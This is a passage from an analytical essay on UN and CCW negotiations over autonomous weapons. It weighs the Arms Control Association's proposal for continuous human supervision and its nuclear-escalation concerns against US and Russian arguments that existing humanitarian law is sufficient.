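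It is unclear how many governments would join such talks. The 166 states that voted for the second resolution had agreed only to two days of discussion, though Human Rights Watch (2024) took the vote as a sign of the urgent need to open treaty negotiations. A better indication is the joint statement Brazil delivered for 42 countries in September 2025, which said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. But according to Automated Decision Research, they specified negotiations "within the CCW." Some of them might not join talks held elsewhere, particularly US allies that would not want to regulate weapons without the United States.

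The chief objection is that the countries with the most advanced weapons, above all Russia and the United States, would stay out. Several states argued to Guterres in 2024 that the experts group was valuable because it included the countries with the greatest capabilities. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom CIGI quotes, warned in February 2026 that UN efforts to write binding rules risked "becoming increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities." A treaty could also put its members at a disadvantage if they gave up weapons that their enemies kept.

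Supporters reply that a treaty can influence states that never join. Members would change what their forces buy and their companies export, and they could object to certain weapons in joint operations with allies. Over time, using a prohibited weapon may embarrass even a government that never promised to give it up. The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines is some evidence for this. The United States never joined, but it almost entirely stopped using such mines for decades. In 2025, 159 states still voted for the Assembly's resolution supporting that treaty, and only Russia voted against.

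The mine treaty also shows how such a norm can weaken. The United States supplied antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbors of Russia, moved to leave the treaty. Autonomous weapons would be a harder case because many armies had decided by the 1990s that they could manage without antipersonnel mines, but the same armies now expect autonomy to become more important.

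A treaty made outside the CCW would probably do little at first to restrain Russia or the United States. It could still matter if it attracted countries that make or buy large numbers of drones but have not firmly opposed new rules. Turkey and Poland, which abstained in 2025, and Ukraine, which abstained in 2024, would be more important members than dozens of states with no such weapons. Serious preparations for talks outside the CCW might also encourage compromise in Geneva, a role similar to the one Kmentt saw for the Assembly. But this would work only if Russia and the United States preferred to help write the rules rather than ignore a treaty written by others.

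## What does the Association want, and how good is its case?

The Arms Control Association wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that fight without continuous human supervision, and rules for other autonomous weapons. Its main reason is that unsupervised weapons could help start a nuclear war by accident. That argument is plausible, but little of it rests on observed events, and supervision would remove only part of the danger. The more ordinary case for new law is stronger, because existing law leaves many questions about machines that choose targets unanswered.

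### What the Association asked for

The Arms Control Association sent its submission to Guterres in May 2024. The Association wants to ban fully autonomous weapons and automated command systems that direct a battle, whenever either operates in combat without continuous human supervision. Including command systems is unusual, since the Geneva talks deal only with weapons. States would regulate all other lethal weapons with autonomous features so that their use complies with humanitarian law and people are accountable for it. The Association does not define "continuous human supervision" or say where states should negotiate the treaty.

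It then makes three recommendations to the General Assembly, all of them about nuclear risk:

1. Nuclear-armed states should keep every decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. They should also build "tripwires" into their command systems, which would automatically block any step toward nuclear use that no person had approved.
2. All states should keep uninterrupted human control over autonomous weapons that might attack another country's nuclear forces, and should not let software order such attacks.
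3. An expert body should study the algorithms used in nuclear command and control and consider limits on them.

In its submission, the Association called agreement on human control over nuclear launches "the most pressing priority," which puts this ahead of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Its executive director, Daryl Kimball, restated the position in July 2026 at a meeting of Nobel laureates in Italy. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) again called for binding rules on autonomous weapons. He spoke of "human oversight" and "meaningful human control" but did not repeat the test of continuous supervision. He also expanded the nuclear proposals, calling for nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing expert group and to keep AI out of the selection of nuclear targets.

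Part of the first recommendation has come about. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear use in November 2024, and Russia and the United States each made similar commitments in 2026. Kimball complains that the major nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how to put the principle into practice.

### From drones to nuclear war

Nuclear-armed states try to make sure that some of their missiles would survive a surprise attack, usually by hiding them on submarines or on trucks that keep moving. The Association fears that autonomous weapons could undermine this. Suppose that countries A and B are in a crisis, and B relies on missiles carried by trucks:

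1. A sends a swarm of autonomous drones that can circle for hours, and they find some of the trucks.
2. B notices the drones. It cannot tell whether they are there to watch or to attack, and it fears a disarming strike, meaning one that destroys its missiles before it can use them.
3. B raises its alert level so that its crews can launch quickly.
4. B now has less time to check any warning. A false alarm, or a drone attack that nobody in A ordered, becomes more likely to end in a nuclear launch.

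The first step is mostly a forecast. In *Arms Control Tomorrow*, a report that the Association published without adopting its views, Bugos (2023) writes that AI could improve the search for mobile missiles and submarines, but also that these targets "have long proved elusive." The Association names no test or operation in its submission in which drones found them. The nearest thing to evidence is Sea Hunter, a US Navy prototype designed to search for submarines. Klare (2019) reports in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* that it had sailed from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back without a crew. The voyage demonstrated the ship's endurance but did not show that it could track submarines.

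The second step only requires B to believe that the drones might be effective, whether or not they are. The Association acknowledges that states worried about disarming strikes with conventional weapons long before autonomous ones. The third step is an inference about how a frightened government would behave. B might instead shoot down the drones or, as Kimball suggests, build more missiles.

The fourth step has the strongest historical support. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty correctly judged this to be a computer error and did not report it to superiors. The incident is good evidence that false alarms happen and that a skeptical person can keep one from escalating, but it did not involve drones.

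Bugos drew on five online workshops held in 2021 and 2022, with 12 to 20 participants each, so the report collects expert judgments but does not measure the risk. It also records some doubts, including a 2022 remark by the top US general, Mark Milley, that Russia's new hypersonic missiles, another much-feared technology, had not had "really significant or game-changing effects" in Ukraine.

The Association describes a second way nuclear war could start: both sides' automated command systems could react to each other faster than people can follow. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, compares this to stock-trading algorithms, whose interactions have caused costly surprises. The analogy is useful, but it doesn't show that command systems would behave the same way.

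The United States, in its 2024 submission to Guterres, called it "premature" to conclude that autonomous weapons cause escalation, since responsible states had used them for years without such results. However, the long-serving systems it describes, such as the Phalanx and Patriot, mainly shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft. They do not search for another country's nuclear forces, so their record is weak evidence about the scenario. The United States argues more convincingly that the loss of an unmanned craft kills nobody and so creates less pressure to retaliate. But Kmentt argues that governments may use force more readily when their own soldiers are not at risk. Neither offers evidence about which effect is larger.

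The remedy is also poorly suited to the danger. Even if an officer in A supervised every drone, B could not see that and would be just as afraid. Supervision would mainly help to prevent attacks that nobody ordered. The Association's second recommendation, to keep AI out of any conventional forces assigned to attack nuclear ones, goes further. The Association also wants nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would help because B could then wait to find out what the drones were doing.

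### Supervision and meaningful human control

Most campaigners ask for "meaningful human control" instead of continuous supervision. The difference matters for weapons like the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends warships. It can fire at an incoming missile without anyone pulling a trigger, because a person would often be too slow to react.

On a natural reading, the Phalanx passes the Association's test. Klare writes that operators are always present and can take over. It is doubtful that they could step in during the few seconds that matter, but the Association asks only for supervision.

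Meaningful human control is in one way more demanding because, as Sauer explains, operators need enough information about the target, enough control over the weapon, and the ability to assess its effects. Nobody on the ship assesses each missile, but the crew exercises control mostly in advance, because the gun is fixed to the ship, fires at objects rather than people, and works within tight limits that the crew understands. Sauer would consider exempting such systems if their only use is to protect lives by hitting incoming munitions.

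The tests give different answers in other cases. An officer who watches a screen and approves every strike that a program suggests is supervising continuously, but has no meaningful control if the approval is a reflex. If a crew sent the Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars, over an area with no civilians for half an hour, the limits on target, time and place might amount to meaningful control, even though nobody supervised the attack.

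Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) treats users' understanding of how a system works as a key part of meaningful control. The Association's test would be better if it included this, because a supervisor who does not understand the system will not know when to intervene.

Supervision is at least easier to check after the fact, because investigators can ask whether anyone was watching. But it requires a communications link, which an enemy can jam or use to locate the weapon. Sauer lists not needing this link among the main attractions of autonomy. Under the Association's rule, a drone that lost its link would have to stop attacking. The ban would therefore cover some of the weapons that armed forces want most, which makes it a serious proposal but hard to get them to accept.

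### Is existing law enough?

The United States argues in its submission that humanitarian law already prohibits some uses of autonomous weapons and regulates the others. It wants states to clarify how the law applies before asking whether it has gaps. Russia also says existing law is sufficient, and in October 2026 it refused to support an immediate ban, according to Kitson (2026), in *Russia, US reject a ban on autonomous AI weapons*.

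Bonnie Docherty (2018) of Human Rights Watch, in *Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, uses the Martens clause to argue that there is a gap in the law. This old provision of humanitarian law says that where no specific rule exists, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people. Docherty argues that autonomous weapons violate the principles of humanity because they have no compassion and cannot appreciate the value of a life. She also argues that they violate the public conscience, and takes the objections of many governments, AI researchers and religious leaders as evidence.

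The argument does not quite establish a gap in the law. The Martens clause is already law, so if it rules out these weapons, a treaty would only confirm that. The United States cites the same clause to argue nearly the opposite, that if a new weapon protects civilians better, using it is likely to be more ethical than not using it. The clause is too vague for a commander to use in deciding whether a particular weapon is lawful, which is a good reason to write a more specific rule.

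The United States has in effect conceded that the law needs more detail. With six allies, it proposed draft articles under which a soldier may rely on a weapon's autonomous functions only in good faith and with due diligence, considering their likely performance, the alternatives, and the urgency of the situation. The dispute is therefore more about whether the detailed rules should be binding than about whether to write them. The ICRC similarly says that the law restricts these weapons but "does not provide all the answers," and adds that clear rules would spare manufacturers costly redesigns.

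One unanswered question is who would be accountable for an unlawful killing. Sauer and Klare both raise it, and Sauer points out that "a machine cannot be court-martialed." The United States replies that the law binds states and people, not machines, and that both remain responsible. This is correct but incomplete, because under the draft articles a commander who relied on a weapon diligently and in good faith might have broken no law even if the weapon killed civilians by mistake. The same can happen when an ordinary missile malfunctions, but it could become more common with weapons whose behavior is harder to predict.

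National policy fills some of the gaps. The Pentagon requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Many states also have a legal duty to review new weapons, as Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) notes, but not all do. Kimball objects to relying on national policies because governments can change them, and this objection seems right.

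In its *Explanation of vote* on the 2025 military AI resolution, the United States said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" as a violation of national sovereignty. This objection has little to do with gaps in the law, so proving that the law is inadequate would not answer it.

### Would autonomous weapons spare civilians?

The United States also argues that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians. Better sensors could identify targets more accurately, and commanders could wait longer before striking because they would know more. New restrictions might leave armies using "dumb" weapons that kill more bystanders. According to Sauer, supporters of autonomy add that machines feel no fear and have no instinct to protect themselves, so they can hold their fire.

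Klare doubts that machines could make the necessary distinctions. Fighters in recent wars have mounted guns on ordinary pickup trucks and hidden them under tarpaulins, and snipers have fired from apartment buildings where families live. Klare misstates the rule of proportionality as using no more force than needed. The rule forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Sauer notes that even experienced commanders find it difficult to weigh that harm against the advantage.

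Some of Klare's technical evidence is old, including a 2017 experiment in which image-recognition software repeatedly misidentified a turtle as a rifle. Such software has improved greatly since, but GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, still finds that the autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in cities. Neither side compares the weapons with human soldiers in the same conditions.

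The American argument is effective against a ban on all autonomous weapons, but neither the Association nor the ICRC proposes one. It is less effective against a requirement for supervision, because many of the benefits it lists come from giving commanders better information, which they would still have if they had to supervise the weapon.

### Definitions and verification

The United States told Guterres that states expected different outcomes because they disagreed about which weapons were under discussion. That disagreement has narrowed a little. By March 2026, states were starting to accept the disputed word "identify," according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

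This is a weak reason to put off negotiations. The Pentagon has had a working definition since 2012, which it says it wrote to describe weapons like the Phalanx. States can settle what a treaty should cover only by negotiating. A definition can still be too narrow. China says it supports a ban, but according to Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, the former VCDNP intern who wrote about the Global South, it describes the weapons so narrowly that the ban would exclude those likely to appear on a battlefield.

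Verification is a much more serious problem. Sauer, the only one of the magazine's feature writers discussed here to examine it directly, points out that full autonomy may come down to "flipping a software switch." An inspector could examine a drone in its hangar and learn nothing about how it will behave in combat. Counting factories or machines would not help much either, because much of the technology is also civilian. Sauer still calls for a "verifiable ban" but leaves the method to "creative arms control solutions."

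One partial answer is that weapons can automatically record what they do, as the United States notes in its submission. These logs could help investigators after an attack, but the state that owns the weapon would hold them and could refuse to share them. Another answer is that many of the laws of war have no inspection system either, and they still shape how armies train and what they buy.

That second answer holds for rules that protect civilians, because a state gains something by following them whatever its enemy does, but it doesn't help much with nuclear risk. In the scenario above, B would need to know during the crisis that A's drones were under human control, and A could not easily prove it. The proposed tripwires would also be hard to verify, since no nuclear power is likely to let a rival inspect its command systems.

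### Rivalry between states

Kmentt's feature is mainly a reply to states that are reluctant to limit themselves because they cannot check on their rivals. Kmentt argues that a weapon beyond human control offers no clear military advantage, so states should lose little by giving it up. Governments that refuse rules until everyone joins are also, in effect, accepting weapons they believe to be unlawful.

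The second argument is stronger. The first is hard to reconcile with Kmentt's own remark that armed forces want these weapons for their speed, which often reduces human control. A state may gain an advantage from a weapon it cannot fully control, at least until something goes wrong.

Hoppenbrouwers finds that a country's security situation predicts its position better than membership in the Global South does. Brazil and Mexico, far from the most likely battlefields, side with the small states that want strict rules. India considers existing law sufficient and already uses AI to power drone swarms, and Turkey, which is close to several conflicts, opposes new law. Hoppenbrouwers expected more countries to accept the weapons as their rivals acquired them. Support for negotiations in Geneva has grown since then, though governments can call for a treaty while buying drones.

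Pakistan favors legal restrictions on autonomous weapons, but it is also funding military AI, with India in mind. In 2023 it told the experts group that reducing humanitarian risks could not substitute for dealing with the "security dimension." This is close to the Association's own argument, and it comes from a nuclear-armed state. But the group's work centers on humanitarian law, so even a successful protocol might leave out the nuclear dangers that concern the Association most.
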